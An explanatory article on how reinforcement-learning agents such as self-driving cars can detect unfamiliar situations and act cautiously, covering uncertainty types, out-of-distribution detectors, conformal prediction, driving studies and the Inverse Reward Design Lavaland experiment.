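# Learning to behave cautiously in novel situations: uncertainty-aware and counterfactual methods for autonomous agents

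## What caution in a novel situation means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to score higher. Engineers use this method for robots and vehicles, among other things. An agent learns from a limited set of situations and will encounter others once it is in use.

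*Learning to Be Cautious* by Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets snow for the first time, having learned to drive from experience on clear roads. Snow makes the road more dangerous and the camera images unlike anything in the training data. A person would slow down, but ordinary training does not teach the car to do so. All its rewards came from clear roads, where driving at normal speed worked well, and by default it extrapolates from those roads to snowy ones.

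### States, rewards and policies

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the car's position and speed and the road ahead. An *action* is something the agent can choose to do in that state, such as braking, accelerating or changing lanes. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, perhaps +1 for every stretch of road covered and a large negative number for a collision. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and it may assign probabilities to several actions.

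A good policy has to look further than the next reward. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that sets how much later rewards count: a reward *i* steps ahead counts γ^i times its face value. The *return* adds up the discounted rewards, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues define the value of a policy π under a reward function r as the expected return, scaled by 1 − γ:

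v(π; r) = (1 − γ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The E stands for an average over all random outcomes. The scaling puts returns on the same scale as rewards, so a car that earns 1 at every step has a return of exactly 1. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 for a collision ten steps ahead lowers the return by about 3.5, which is much more than the car gains from steady driving. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the same collision doesn't affect the return.

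A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a single model consisting of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the probabilities of the starting states, and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For example, how the car got into the left lane does not affect what happens when it brakes there.

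Mohammedalamen and colleagues split the agent's world into two MDPs, a familiar one and a novel one. The agent receives rewards and learns in the familiar one. After its designers deploy it, it gets no reward and learns nothing more. The researchers call this arrangement train-and-deploy and consider it the most common for current AI systems. The agent's first response to the snow therefore matters, because the agent can't learn from it and respond better the next time.

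Caution serves a different purpose in some other work. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) train an agent in varied practice environments and let it keep learning in the new one, as a planetary rover might draw on its experience of terrain on Earth. Being careful at first gives the agent time to collect information. A train-and-deploy agent doesn't get this benefit because it stops learning before it is deployed.

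Two features of the split limit the conclusions it supports. The novel MDP has no reward function, so the experimenters judge by inspection whether the agent's behaviour looks cautious. They also assume that the agent is uncertain only about rewards and knows how its actions change the state. The snow example doesn't fit this assumption, because the uncertainty there includes whether braking will stop the car.

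### Two kinds of uncertainty

A gambler rolling a die she knows is fair cannot predict which face will come up. This uncertainty is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from chance. If the die might be loaded, she is also unsure of the probabilities. That uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from her lack of knowledge. According to Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, additional information can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. For example, the gambler can estimate the probabilities of the suspect die by rolling it a hundred times, but doing the same with the fair die will not help her predict its next roll.

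If she has no idea which way the suspect die leans, she will give every face a probability of one in six, as she would for the fair die, so the probabilities alone don't distinguish the two cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that must decide immediately. It matters when the agent can refuse, wait, or act to find out more, and a car on an unfamiliar road can often do at least one of these.

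The most widely used way to put numbers on the distinction relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

epistemic = total − aleatoric

Here the total is the entropy of the agent's overall prediction, and the aleatoric part is the average entropy that would remain if the agent knew which of its candidate models was true. If a trick die either always shows one or always shows six, and the gambler gives each even odds, the total is one bit. Knowing which die it was would let her predict every throw, so the aleatoric part is zero and the whole bit is epistemic. For the fair die the total is larger, about 2.58 bits, and all of it is aleatoric. The gambler is less able to predict the fair die, even though it is entirely familiar to her.

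Only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, can mark a situation as novel. Gusts on an exposed bridge are as unpredictable on the thousandth crossing as on the first, so an agent that avoids all chance will avoid the bridge however well it knows it. Mohammedalamen and colleagues make this objection to risk-averse uses of distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole spread of possible returns instead of their average. The spread reflects both chance and lack of knowledge, so an agent that avoids wide spreads also avoids gambles it understands.

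More data reduces epistemic uncertainty only if the data are informative about the case in question, as Young (2026) shows with a simple example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden coin toss fixes the right answer at one place. All the training data come from another place, where the answers are random and unrelated to the coin. No amount of this data lowers the learner's uncertainty about the first place, but a single observation there removes it. Similarly, another million kilometres of driving on dry road may reveal nothing about grip on snow, while a few minutes on snow would reveal a lot. Young also shows that if a small share η of the training data comes from the place that matters, the uncertainty falls, but the number of examples needed grows as 1/η. If one drive in ten thousand is on snow, a fleet needs about ten thousand drives before its data begin to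 help.

Researchers also agree less about what epistemic uncertainty is than the textbook contrast suggests. For the trick die, it is as large as two candidates can make it if the term means disagreement between candidate models, but close to zero if it means how many candidates remain, since only two are left. A position paper, *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), sets out this conflict and adds a third reading, distance from well-explored data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) goes further and argues that two terms cannot cover all the quantities researchers use them for. It proposes starting from the decision at hand and the loss attached to it. That is sensible advice for caution, because the uncertainty that matters for the car is about how good or bad the results of its available actions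 would be.

### Caution as a response to unfamiliarity

Mohammedalamen and colleagues define cautious behaviour as "risk aversion in the face of epistemic uncertainty" that remains after repeated interaction with the environment. Risk aversion means giving up some average reward to avoid the worst cases. Suppose two reward models fit the car's experience equally well. Keeping up speed on snow earns 4 under one model and −1 under the other, while slowing down earns 1 under both. Keeping up speed averages 1.5, so an agent that maximises average reward will do it. A risk-averse agent may prefer the certain 1. On a dry road, both models would give much the same reward for speed, so the risk-averse agent would drive on normally.

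The definition is meant to capture three habits people have in unfamiliar settings. They seek oversight when they can get it, as a self-driving car might by calling a remote operator. When options look about equally good, they prefer the one whose outcome they can predict. They also prefer situations in which a mistake would do less harm, which is one reason they drive slowly when they are unsure of the road surface.

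Aversion to epistemic risk does not guarantee cautious behaviour. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021), the earlier preprint of the work, warns in a footnote against equating the two, because whether a robust policy looks cautious depends on the beliefs behind it. If every candidate model treats snow as ordinary road, the models do not disagree, so the agent does not slow down. Aversion to epistemic risk can also make an agent less cautious. An agent that has hardly ever stopped on a motorway might treat stopping as the unfamiliar option and drive on. The agent's behaviour therefore depends heavily on where its beliefs come from. In the 2025 paper, they come from an ensemble of separately trained reward models.

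*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) takes a blunter approach. It describes an algorithm that assigns negative value to novelty, on the grounds that novelty is a sign of danger. It also argues that in fully general environments an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own and needs outside guidance. By contrast, the definition used by Mohammedalamen and colleagues does not penalise novelty itself, so an agent may enter a new situation if doing so is acceptable under every plausible reward model.

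### Safety specified by hand

In most work on safe reinforcement learning, the designer instead tells the agent what counts as safe. The usual formal tool is the *constrained MDP*, which has a cost function c and a limit d as well as a reward r. For example, c might equal 1 whenever the car comes too close to another vehicle. The agent looks for the policy with the highest v(π; r) among those that keep v(π; c) at or below d. A designer can also mark certain actions as safe and steer the agent towards them whenever it has no strong preference, or add a function that rewards behaviour already known to be safe.

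This works well where the designer understands the danger. Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledge that in a simple task with one obviously safe action, building that action in "would be easy and effective". The knowledge required can be fairly modest. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) gives the agent limited knowledge of its own dynamics and a local sense of what is safe, and keeps it inside a "safe padding" while it learns. The paper compares the agent to a trainee pilot, who must at first avoid manoeuvres that will later be routine.

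Designers have to list the unsafe states or the safe actions before the agent meets them, and no such list can be complete for an open road. Entries also go out of date when conditions change. For example, a minimum following distance that suits dry asphalt is too short on ice. Detecting novelty solves only part of the problem. In the "knows what it knows" framework, an agent reports whether it has seen enough of a transition to predict it, but a designer must still decide what the agent should do when it has not.

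Companies that run driverless cars deal with snow largely by making it familiar. Waymo's *creating an all weather driver* (2025) describes driving in snowy cities, closed-course tests in which the car loses traction on ice, and simulation of rare weather. Before its planned service in Minneapolis, Waymo (2025) also tested in heavier snow in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, the Sierra Nevada and upstate New York. This is probably the most dependable way to handle a hazard that developers can anticipate. But Waymo's example of a rare event, a once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans, had already happened. Such preparation doesn't settle what the car should do in a situation that nobody has anticipated.

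### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

Several methods for cautious agents carry the word "counterfactual" in their names, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

The oldest of the methods is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues developed for games such as poker in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. Regret is how much better an action would have done at some decision point than the current policy did. The algorithm has to learn how to act even at points its policy seldom or never reaches, so it weights the regret by the probability of reaching the point "if the player had tried to do so". This supposition is the counterfactual part. It changes only the agent's own steps, while chance and the other players keep their actual probabilities. The supposition is made only within the calculation, and no real event need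 have occurred. It is optional in the setting that Mohammedalamen and colleagues study, where their version of CFR replaces the counterfactual values with ordinary expected returns.

The other two meanings come from the study of cause and effect. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates the upper two with a braking car.

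A driver who asks "What if I brake hard, will my vehicle avoid an accident?" before acting is asking an *interventional question*. It is written P(y | do(x)), the probability of outcome y if the agent brings x about. This differs from P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x is observed. Drivers brake hard mostly when they are already in trouble, so hard braking and accidents will often occur together in recorded traffic even if braking prevents many accidents. Pearl concludes that we cannot answer an interventional question from observational data alone; we need an experiment or assumptions about what causes what.

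"Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" is a *retrospective counterfactual*. The driver did brake and there was no accident, so the question is what would have happened to the same car on the same road if the driver had acted differently a moment earlier. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) uses a medical example to distinguish counterfactual questions from interventional ones. How the risk of heart failure changes if a patient takes up regular exercise is an interventional question, while whether a particular patient would have had heart failure if they had started exercising a year earlier is a counterfactual one.

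Retrospective questions can be harder because even perfect experiments may not answer them. Suppose trials on snow show that half of all cars crash when they brake hard and half crash when they brake gently. The manner of braking might never matter, and half the cars would crash either way. Or it might always matter, because only hard braking avoids a crash on half the stretches of road and only gentle braking does on the other half. Both explanations predict the same trial results. But if a car braked hard and survived, the hard braking made no difference under the first explanation and saved the car under the second. Choosing between them requires a model of how tyres and snow interact on that particular stretch.

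Not every paper keeps to this usage. *Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a driving model that takes in images and text and outputs both language and control actions. Before committing to a plan, the model answers the question "If I follow this plan, what would happen and is that desirable?" The paper calls this counterfactual reasoning, but in Pearl's terms the question is interventional, since the car has not yet done anything. The difference matters in practice for an agent that stops learning once it is deployed. Answering the interventional question can slow the car down before it reaches the ice, while an answer to the retrospective question arrives afterwards and is useful only to whoever trains the agent's successor.

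## How an agent can tell that a situation is unfamiliar

To slow down on unfamiliar ice, a car first needs a signal that the ice is unfamiliar. An ordinary neural network doesn't provide one. A network trained to tell cats from dogs divides its probability between "cat" and "dog" for any image. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that such a network may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the aeroplane has a feature that separates the two.

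An input is *out-of-distribution* if the process that produced the training data would rarely or never produce it. To detect such inputs, engineers add a calculation to the network that scores each input, and they treat a high score as a sign of novelty.

### Ensembles

An *ensemble* consists of several networks trained separately on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and usually receives the examples in a different order, so each learns a slightly different rule. At run time, every network makes a prediction for the same input. The predictions should be similar where the training data determine the answer, but may differ elsewhere, so their disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

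Suppose each of M networks outputs a best estimate μᵢ and a variance σᵢ² for the chance variation around it. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025), which forecasts the paths of pedestrians, splits the ensemble's total variance into two parts:

total variance = average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

The average of the σᵢ² is the aleatoric part and the variance of the μᵢ is the epistemic part. For example, three networks might predict stopping distances of 30, 40 and 50 metres for a car, each with a variance of 4. The aleatoric part is 4 and the epistemic part is (100 + 0 + 100)/3, or about 67. On a familiar dry road the predictions might be 29, 30 and 31 metres, which makes the epistemic part about 0.7.

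Now suppose all three networks predict 30 metres on snow, where the car needs 90. The epistemic part is zero, as if the road were perfectly familiar. This can easily happen, because the networks have the same training data and usually the same design. If every training drive took place on roads with good grip, all three can fit the data with a rule that ignores the road surface. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* that similar networks give a narrow spread even when their shared prediction is wrong. The calculation does not compare the new input with the training data.

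Averaging over more networks doesn't solve this. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that the disagreement between separate ensembles vanishes as each one grows, because their averages become nearly the same. The paper suggests that the same may happen in large models, since each may behave like an ensemble internally.

An ensemble of five networks needs five times the computation of a single network, in training and at run time, and five times the storage. Running the networks in parallel saves time but not computation. The spread of five predictions is also only a rough estimate. Under idealised assumptions, Tangsali and colleagues put its typical error at about 35%.

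### Dropout at run time

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at every step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one of them. Dropout is normally turned off after training, but in *Monte Carlo dropout* engineers leave it on, run the same input through the network several times and measure how much the outputs vary. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies this method to vehicles on a highway. Each run predicts a complete path, and the spread of the paths gives a region of uncertainty around the vehicle's position at each future moment.

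This requires only one trained network, but the repeated runs take time. Tangsali and colleagues used 20 runs per case, which reduces the typical error in the estimated spread to about 16%.

Dropout measures how much the output depends on which units are active, and that does not necessarily increase when the input is unfamiliar. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tests dropout and a related method on networks that locate objects in pictures. When the pictures changed from photographs to tattoos, one network, Faster R-CNN, lost about 76% of its accuracy and its uncertainty nearly doubled, from 0.80 to 1.57. Another, RT-DETRx, lost about 69% of its accuracy, but its uncertainty barely changed.

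Many vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into language and control actions, generate each action by a partly random process, so engineers can sample several actions for the same scene without using dropout. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, observe that the spread of these samples mainly reflects randomness in how a fixed model generates actions. If human demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, the samples will differ widely even in a familiar scene. Lee and Har instead make small random changes to the model's weights and measure how much the resulting actions differ. On a robot manipulation benchmark, this method detected failures better than sampling did when conditions differed from those in training, and it needed no extra training.

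### Distance, density and reconstruction

The inner layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, its *features*. A distance detector compares the features of a new input with those of the training data. After training, engineers compute the average features μ_c of each class c and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around these averages. For a new input x with features e(x), they then compute

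D(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

This is the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class average. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in directions where the training features vary little. Computing it takes one run of the network and a little arithmetic.

A detector that relies on a network's features fails when the network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The network could tell cats from vehicles without learning features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the features of the two animals overlapped heavily. The detector's AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one.

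Even when the features differ, the useful differences may lie in only a few of hundreds of directions. In tests on larger networks, Li and colleagues raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average by measuring distance only in the most useful directions. But they needed examples of the novel images to find those directions, and using the best directions for one kind of novelty made other kinds harder to detect.

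Density detectors learn how probable each input is under the training data and flag improbable ones. Li and colleagues show how this can fail with an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives −2 and 2 the same low density, though a novel input is far more likely to be near 2 than near −2. A low density therefore shows that an input is rare among familiar inputs, but not that it came from a different distribution.

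Reconstruction methods use an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds it. Training on familiar data reduces the difference between the input and its copy, so a large difference at run time suggests that the input is unfamiliar. But an autoencoder that has learned to copy edges and textures in general may also copy an unfamiliar snowy road well, while a familiar but cluttered street may produce a large difference.

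*Random network distillation* replaces the copying task with an arbitrary one. A network learns, on familiar data, to predict the outputs of a second network whose random weights never change. The first network's prediction error is the novelty score. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with eight other scores for detecting when a robot arm is failing at a task. In simulation, random network distillation and a new density-based score were the most accurate. The density-based score took about 0.04 seconds per step, against 1.45 seconds for a method that samples 256 possible action sequences. The comparison leaves out ensembles, partly because of the computation they require.

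### Comparisons on shifted data

Tangsali and colleagues at NVIDIA compared three uncertainty estimators on networks that predict the air pressure and friction on a car's body. The estimators were an ensemble, dropout and a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that replaces the network's last layer and gives a variance that depends on distance in feature space. The team trained the networks on 3,252 fastback designs, in which the roof slopes down to the tail, and tested them on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, whose rear shape is fairly similar, and 100 estate cars, whose rear is much blunter.

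| | Ensemble | Dropout | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Runs per car | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| AUROC, notchbacks against fastbacks | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| AUROC, estates against fastbacks | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Increase in pressure error on estates | 34.6% | 18.3% | 23.5% |
| Increase in pressure uncertainty on estates | 10.8% | 2.9% | 3.9% |

The ensemble was clearly the best at detecting the estate cars, but no method did much better than chance on the notchbacks. Every method's uncertainty grew much less than its error.

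*Calibration* can correct uncertainties that are too small or too large overall. In this study, it meant multiplying them by a factor chosen to match the errors on held-out fastbacks. Dropout's 95% intervals contained the true value only 51% of the time on new fastbacks before calibration, and 95% of the time afterwards. The ensemble's calibrated intervals still contained the true value 95% of the time on the estate cars. Calibration worked less well in a second test on aircraft wing sections at angles outside the training range. The typical error there was 4.7 times the calibrated uncertainty for the Gaussian process and 2 times for dropout. Tangsali and colleagues did not run an ensemble on this test. A single factor can't correct an estimator that responds too weakly to novelty, because it scales the uncertainty on familiar and unfamiliar inputs by the same proportion.

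Ensembles also did best in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), which tested image classifiers on ordinary pictures, heavily corrupted ones and pictures of a new kind. Dropout gave some of the same benefit and used fewer computing resources. Its accuracy fell from 94% on ordinary pictures to 58% on corrupted ones, but it remained confident, so the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.02 to 0.25.

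Results on other kinds of data are less favourable to ensembles. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), which uses tabular data, the ranking of methods changed from one dataset to another, and a variant that needs fewer computing resources, with members that share most of their weights, sometimes beat the full ensemble. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that uncertainty estimates from five networks were hardly better than those from one, on both familiar and shifted data. An ensemble is probably the best default where engineers have the computing resources for one, but they still need to test it on their own system.

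### Conformal prediction

A score can trigger an alarm only after someone chooses a threshold. *Conformal prediction* sets the threshold from held-out examples and guarantees an error rate. Suppose engineers record how far a car overshot its predicted stopping distance on each of 19 stops kept out of training. To get a safety margin that new overshoots will exceed at most 10% of the time, they use the 18th smallest of the 19 overshoots.

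A new stop brings the number of overshoots to 20. If the new stop is of the same kind as the others, its overshoot is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 20th. It exceeds the margin only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. In general, with n held-out scores and an error rate of α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up if necessary. The method works for any network and any pattern of errors, but a poor network needs a larger margin.

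The 10% is an average over the sets of 19 stops the engineers might have recorded. If the stops are independent, about one set in twelve will give a margin that more than 20% of new stops exceed. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore uses a stricter version, which also limits the probability of such a set.

The argument about rankings depends on *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the old and new cases doesn't change the probabilities. This assumption is reasonable for another stop on a dry road but not for the first stop on snow, so the guarantee no longer holds on unfamiliar roads, where it matters most. Suppose the 18th smallest overshoot was 3 metres, and on snow the car always overshoots by at least 40. Each stop on snow then ranks 20th, so the margin fails every time instead of 10% of the time. The margin also stays at 3 metres,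 because all the data behind it come from dry roads.

Coverage can fall far below its target when the data changes. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied models before and after the changes that came with COVID-19, using prediction sets meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time. The sets contained between 83.6% and 99.9% of true answers on validation data, and between 12% and 100% on the later data. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee held on familiar images but failed when the images changed, and that it can also fail when some diagnoses become more or less common.

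*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that how much a guarantee weakens depends on how much the distribution of errors changes. The guarantee may weaken very little for a robot that starts further from the obstacles than it did in training. If no event's probability changes by more than 0.3, for instance, a 90% guarantee can't fall below 60%. But estimating the size of the change usually takes data from the new situation. Methods that adjust the threshold as new results arrive can restore the guaranteed rate on average, though *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures* found that one of them did so only by making its predicted sets much less informative.

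An agent can also break exchangeability through its own behaviour. When its policy changes, it encounters different situations, and *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that the guarantee may then fail. For example, if a car becomes more cautious after its engineers set the threshold, that threshold is based on measurements of the car's earlier behaviour.

When engineers set an alarm threshold from successful runs in familiar settings, the guarantee on false alarms covers only those settings. Xu and colleagues set their robots' thresholds this way. The thresholds worked well in simulation, even after the researchers moved a camera by 10 centimetres mid-task. They tested real robots with a crumpled towel next to an unfamiliar spatula, or with a green towel when training had included only white and grey ones. Most scores performed worse in these tests,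 and some flagged nearly every run as a failure, including successful ones. Some of these alarms may have been reasonable, because successful runs in the new settings were often slow or jerky. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new setting worked better, but a setting with such data is no longer entirely new. Robot safety filters and robots that ask people for help often use conformal thresholds too, and their guarantees also assume that the setting is familiar.

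### What driving models are uncertain about

*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) examines when a simulated self-driving car is most uncertain. The car's model learned by imitating an expert program on about 555,000 recorded examples. For each set of camera and laser readings, it generates 128 possible paths for the next two seconds and follows one of them. The researchers measure uncertainty as the variance of the speeds implied by the 128 paths. All the paths come from a single model, so the variance doesn't measure disagreement within an ensemble, despite the paper's title. Wintel and colleagues acknowledge that this measure can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

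The researchers drove the car along 36 routes and inspected the 100 most uncertain moments. In 83 of them the car was interacting with other road users, and in 36 of these it was changing lanes or crossing a junction. The other 17 had no visible cause, and the researchers think the model had learned misleading connections between the scene and the right action. Collisions occurred in 7 of the 100 scenes and other unsafe behaviour in 9 more. The test routes were in the same towns as the training data, so few of these moments can have been novel in the way that snow is, and most were difficult situations of a familiar kind.

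The researchers also made the car brake whenever the variance exceeded a threshold. They tested this rule in closed loop, meaning that the car's actions changed what it encountered next. With the threshold at 0.4, or a standard deviation of about 0.6 metres per second, collisions with vehicles fell from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre in two towns absent from the training data. The driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, rose from 76.4 to 78.1. On the 36 longer routes, collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the car ran out of time more often and its score fell from 62.6 to 61.9. Scores varied by around five points between tests, so both changes in score may be noise.

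Wintel and colleagues tested whether driving more slowly everywhere could explain the gain in the new towns by lowering the car's speed by fixed amounts, without using the uncertainty. The larger reduction raised the score about as much as the rule did, but caused more timeouts. Some of the rule's braking therefore seems to have come where it was useful.

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to create difficult traffic for training. All the simulated vehicles share one network, which estimates the value of the current situation and the probabilities of the available actions. Uncertainty is the total disagreement in these two outputs across five runs with dropout. Half the vehicles learn only to drive. The other half also receive a reward for increasing the uncertainty of their three nearest neighbours.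 This reward depends on the change in uncertainty rather than its level, since otherwise a vehicle could earn it just by approaching a neighbour that was already uncertain.

To see what the uncertainty measured, Marvi and colleagues sorted about 113,000 drives by individual vehicles on 10,000 maps into ten equal groups by uncertainty. In the most uncertain group, 14.96% of the drives ended in failure (a collision, leaving the road or not finishing), compared with 1.01% in the least uncertain group. They also converted the uncertainty into a predicted probability of failure, which differed from the actual failure rate by only 1.4 percentage points on average.

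The network had not seen these maps in training, but they came from the same Waymo dataset as the training maps, so the result shows that uncertainty predicts failure in new examples of familiar traffic. The comparison is between whole drives, so it doesn't show how early the uncertainty rises before a crash. Adding dropout to ordinary training lowered the share of vehicles that reached their goal without a collision from 99.29% to 98.50%, although the full method raised it to 99.41%.

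### Uncertainty as an alarm

Uncertainty scores respond to difficulty as well as novelty. Li and colleagues found this in image classifiers. Familiar photographs that contain several objects have more than one correct label, and networks are often uncertain about them. Scores based on this uncertainty separated such photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

A car can usually respond sensibly to either a crowded junction or an unfamiliar road surface by slowing down, since both call for more time to react. It doesn't need to distinguish between them. The distinction matters more when the response takes more effort. A remote operator may be able to help with a strange obstacle but add little at an ordinary busy junction, and engineers who collect training data wherever uncertainty is high may gather thousands of examples of junctions and none of snow.

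False alarms are also a problem because novelty is rare. Suppose an alarm detects 90% of novel situations and goes off in 10% of familiar ones, and one situation in 1,000 is novel. Out of 100,000 situations, it will flag 90 novel ones and 9,990 familiar ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be about something new. Even in the most uncertain group of drives in the self-play study, about 85% ended without a failure. A car that stopped at every alarm would therefore make far too many unnecessary stops, but slowing down slightly might be acceptable.

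The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence about whether a situation is familiar. When Li and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, common confidence-based scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. In another of their experiments, adding familiar data reduced a classifier's epistemic uncertainty and made it worse at detecting novel images. The amount of training data can also affect how cautious an agent learns to be. A car should not drive at full speed in conditions its designers never tested just because its uncertainty is low. Tangsali and colleagues recommend testing such scores on deliberately shifted cases as well as familiar ones before relying on them as safeguards.

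## Avoiding outcomes whose reward is unknown

An agent that can measure its uncertainty still needs a rule for acting on it. One family of methods gives the agent many plausible reward functions instead of one, and has it choose a plan that does acceptably even under the unfavourable ones. Such an agent can avoid an outcome without any evidence that it is bad, because the agent cannot rule out that it is.

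### A designer's reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target across grass and dirt. She writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalises grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her function has no penalty for it, and a robot that maximises the function may drive straight through lava. The paper calls her function the *proxy reward* because it stands in for the *true reward*, which would penalise lava.

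"Inverse Reward Design" proposes that the robot should treat the proxy reward as evidence about the true reward. Alice chose the proxy because it produced good behaviour on the maps she had in mind, which contain no lava. Her choice is evidence about grass and dirt but not about lava, because she could have chosen the same proxy whether she considers lava deadly or harmless.

To put this in a formula, let φ(ξ) be a list of features of a route ξ, such as how many cells of each terrain it crosses. The reward of the route is wᵀφ(ξ), the sum of the features multiplied by their weights w. Let φ̄ be the average features of the routes that the robot takes in training when it follows Alice's proxy. The robot's belief that w are the true weights, its *posterior*, is then

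P(w | proxy, training environment) ∝ P(w) · exp(β wᵀφ̄) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's belief about w before it sees the proxy. The term wᵀφ̄ measures how good the training behaviour would be if w were the true weights, so weights that make Alice's choice look sensible become more probable. β sets how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy she could have written, which corrects for weights under which any proxy would have done well.

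No training route crosses lava, whichever proxy Alice might have written, so the lava entry in φ̄ is always zero. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the robot's initial beliefs about the weights are independent, its belief about the lava weight does not change.

Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. The researchers instead either use a sample of proxies or treat the training behaviour as β expert demonstrations. The second approach lets them use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers rewards from behaviour.

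To plan cautiously, the robot draws a set of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and chooses the route with the best worst case:

chosen route = the ξ that maximises the smallest of w₁ᵀφ(ξ), w₂ᵀφ(ξ), …

Some of the sampled weights will penalise lava heavily, so any route through lava has a poor worst case. The robot therefore avoids lava if it can.

### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps they call Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

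In two of the four conditions, the robot could perceive lava as a separate category or combination of categories. In the side-effects condition, it had a feature for each terrain, and the weight on the lava feature had no influence on behaviour in training. In the reward-hacking condition, it had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. The posterior gives equal support to weights on either sensor, so a cautious robot prefers a target that both sensors recognise.

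In the other two conditions, lava had no feature of its own. Each cell produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. In the raw-observations condition, the designer fitted a linear reward function to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, with rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Many sets of weights fit familiar terrain about equally well but give very different rewards to lava, so the robot could be uncertain about lava's reward even though no feature identified lava. In the classifier condition, the designer trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigned the rewards to those labels.

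The researchers measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered lava and reported it in bar charts without printing the values. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed the proxy literally. Results with raw observations were close to those in the two simpler conditions, but the classifier condition was much harder for every method. The classifier had to give each lava cell a familiar label, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one "target". The inference also used these labels, which had already discarded much of the information that made lava look unusual.

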